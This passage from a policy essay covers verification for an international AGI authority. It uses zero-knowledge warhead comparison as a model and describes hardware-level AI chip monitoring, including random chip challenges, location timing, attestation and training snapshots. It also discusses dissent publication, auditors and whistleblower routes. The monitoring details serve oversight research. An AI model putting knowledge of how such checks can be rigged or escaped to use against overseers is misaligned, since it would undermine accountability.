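A genuine warhead would give a reading at least 200 counts too low only about once in 400 times. One such reading proves little, because Glaser and colleagues' array has 367 detectors and chance would produce about one. But if 25 detectors came out 200 short on average, the noise in that average would be 71 ÷ √25, or about 14, and chance would no longer be a believable explanation. In Glaser and colleagues' simulation, which used a total of 1,000 counts, the fake made the counts too high instead, and 60 to 65 detectors were enough to catch it more than 99 percent of the time.

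The preload has to vary at random as well. If the host always put in exactly 3,200 bubbles, the only variation would come from the 1,800 that the warhead added. The totals would vary by about 42 instead of 71, and the inspector could calculate the secret number from that variation.

A dishonest host could still try to preload the detectors to suit the fake, putting in 3,400 bubbles so that the fake also reaches 5,000. To prevent this, the host must supply the detectors in matching sets, and the inspector chooses at random which set to use on the item under test and which on a reference warhead known to be genuine. If the host rigs one set and the inspector uses it on the reference warhead, the results are

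3,400 + 1,800 = 5,200 for the genuine warhead

3,200 + 1,600 = 4,800 for the fake

and both are wrong. Rigging both sets doesn't help, because the genuine warhead will then always read 5,200. The host has a 50 percent chance of getting away with rigging one set, but only about a 3 percent chance of doing so five times in a row. The inspector's choice must therefore be impossible to predict.

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, demonstrated the technique by showing that two objects matched without revealing their shape or composition. Its most attractive feature for public accountability, though not the physicists' main concern, is that the readings contain no secrets if the warheads are genuine. The inspector could therefore publish all the readings, and any statistician could check the conclusion.

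The public would still have to trust that the reference warhead was real and that nobody had swapped it. *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a review from Sandia National Laboratories by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, examines this weakness among other practical ones. The test also cannot show whether the country has other warheads hidden elsewhere.

### Yes-or-no tests for AI chips

The 2014 journal article *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* suggests that similar techniques could compare confidential data in fields other than disarmament. An equivalent test for AI would show inspectors whether a developer had followed a rule without revealing anything about the model.

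Several researchers have proposed tests of this kind. Belfield describes one in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with a secret training run, but the auditor learns nothing about what it is computing. If 1 percent of a data centre's chips were secretly in use, challenging 300 of them would find at least one with a probability of

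1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent

The arithmetic is the same as for the test with 1,000 failures, but the conclusion is firmer here because the auditor draws the chips at random, while nobody can randomly sample everything that future attackers will ask a model to do.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI through hardware. One checks where a chip is by timing its reply to a signal from a trusted computer. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 3,000 kilometres in 10 milliseconds, so a chip that replies within that time is at most 1,500 kilometres away. In another, a protected part of the chip signs a statement that a training run stayed below a limit, without revealing the model's design, data or weights.

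A full zero-knowledge proof that a company trained a large model as it claims would take too much computation. Ansari describes a substitute in which the developer saves snapshots of the model during training. Inspectors then repeat a few stretches of the training on computers that both sides trust, and check whether the result matches the next snapshot.

Most of these tools are not ready for a treaty, and Ansari found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. Protected areas on chips have a long history of security flaws, and those on current AI chips could not yet cover the hundreds or thousands of chips in a large training run. Meters built into chips could take up to four years to develop and another four to come into wide enough use.

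Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, they write that states could eventually combine six largely independent kinds of check, from chip features to interviews with staff. They also warn that careless verification could leak secrets and concentrate power, and that reliably checking whether a technical rule is followed does not show that the rule prevents the harm people worry about.

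Baker and colleagues' last warning matters most for a public conclusion. The warhead test works because everyone agrees what a genuine warhead is and the inspector has one for comparison. There is no comparable reference model that everyone accepts as safe. A "yes" from the chips can therefore show that a training run stayed within a limit, but not that the resulting model is harmless. In a yes-or-no test, the device also handles the secret evidence and reveals only its answer, so the public would need to see the exact rule, the device's design and its error rates. Ansari notes proposals to use open-source designs for this reason.

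### Publishing methods and dissents

The authority could publish the reasoning behind each conclusion, along with any disagreement among its experts. The OPCW published its reasoning in its 2023 report on the Douma attack. In American intelligence agencies' joint estimates, an agency that rejects a finding can say so and give its reasons.

The October 2002 US intelligence estimate on Iraq shows how this can go wrong. In the secret version, the State Department's intelligence office explained why it doubted that Iraq's aluminium tubes were for centrifuges. In the public version, the agencies wrote only that "some" specialists thought the tubes were probably for conventional weapons. Readers could not tell that these specialists included experts at the Energy Department, which knew most about centrifuges, or who the others were. The government published more of the dissent in July 2003, after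 the invasion.

An AGI authority would therefore need a rule requiring the public version to state how many of its experts disagreed, what their expertise was and, as far as security allows, why they disagreed. The public version should also report how much effort each test took. The main drawback is that developers can learn how to pass the tests from a detailed description of the method. The authority could limit this by describing last year's tests in full and this year's only in outline.

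### Legislators and auditors with clearance

Some facts will be too dangerous to publish for years, but somebody outside the authority should still check them. In the United States, members of the congressional intelligence committees can read secret files. The Senate committee's 2004 inquiry established when the government had obtained the Niger letters, which no newspaper could have done alone. But senators reviewing the Iran deal could not read the Parchin arrangement.

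Clearance doesn't help much if the people who hold it cannot get advice or speak publicly. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller learned of a secret surveillance programme and wrote to Vice President Cheney that he felt unable to evaluate it fully because he could not consult his staff or a lawyer. Voters learned of his doubts only after the New York Times exposed the programme in December 2005.

An international authority would face the further problem that not every country has a legislature that can challenge its government. Scher and colleagues also mention a common intelligence-sharing rule that forbids the recipient to pass material on without the supplier's permission, possibly even to an oversight body. A government could thus give the authority a tip and prevent it from sharing that tip with the people who check its work.

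A panel of auditors might work better than a committee of legislators from many countries. States without a seat on the council could appoint the auditors, who would have their own technical staff and access to any file, including intelligence. Each year the auditors could check a random sample of the authority's public conclusions against the evidence and publish how many they judged accurate, incomplete or misleading. This design is an inference from the cases. Governments with valuable intelligence sources would probably resist it.

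### Publication unless someone objects

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments and reviews their economies, has a similar problem with confidential information, since a careless sentence in one of its reports could start a run on a currency. By default, it publishes its reports on member countries. A government can object, or ask the IMF to delete passages that are highly sensitive for financial markets, but the great majority of reports are published. The IMF also makes most of its executive board's papers public after three years.

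The IAEA's rules keep information secret by default, while the IMF publishes its report on a country unless the government objects. The default probably matters a lot for facts that are merely embarrassing, which a government might not volunteer but would also rather not be seen suppressing.

If publication requires a government's consent, the governments with the most to hide are the most likely to refuse. The IMF has some leverage over borrowers because its management will generally not recommend its largest loans unless the borrower agrees to publish the staff report. An AGI authority could have similar leverage if it controlled access to advanced chips, as Belfield proposes. It could require governments to consent to publication before their countries could import the chips.

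Most types of secret would also need an expiry date. One reasonable scheme, again an inference, would release embarrassing facts within a year, commercial information after about five years, and security flaws a fixed time after their repair. Dangerous model weights and methods would have no expiry date, but every few years someone would have to justify keeping them secret. The authority would have to publish the dates and release the information automatically. The IAEA, by contrast, did not publish its 1996 rule for opening its Board papers and hardly applied it.

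An independent body should settle disputes over what information is too dangerous to release. In the United States, the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel hears appeals from people who have failed to get a document declassified, and it has often ordered at least partial release. But appeals can take years, and most of the panel's members come from the departments that keep the secrets. If an appeal about an AI model took that long, the public might have lost interest in the model by the time it was decided.

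### Staff who can report a misleading conclusion

All these arrangements depend on the authority's managers describing their files honestly, so employees need a safe way to report managers who don't. Baker and colleagues favour whistleblower programmes that are narrow in scope and not public. That is sensible for model weights and attack methods, which an angry employee could otherwise release publicly. But a private channel that goes no higher than the Director-General would repeat the OPCW's mistake with its dissenting inspectors.

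American intelligence employees can send an urgent complaint outside their own agency, to Congress. They file it with an inspector general, who passes it on for delivery to the congressional intelligence committees. In August 2019 an employee used this process to report that President Trump had asked Ukraine to investigate a political rival. The inspector general found the complaint credible. The acting intelligence director at first withheld it from Congress, but it became public on 26 September, six weeks after the employee filed it.

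The route worked only because the inspector general told Congress that a complaint existed. Trump dismissed him the following April. A reviewer at an AGI authority would need a fixed term and protection from removal by the Director-General or any single government. The reviewer should also be required to disclose when an employee with access to the evidence has challenged a public conclusion and whether the challenge succeeded, since this reveals no secrets.
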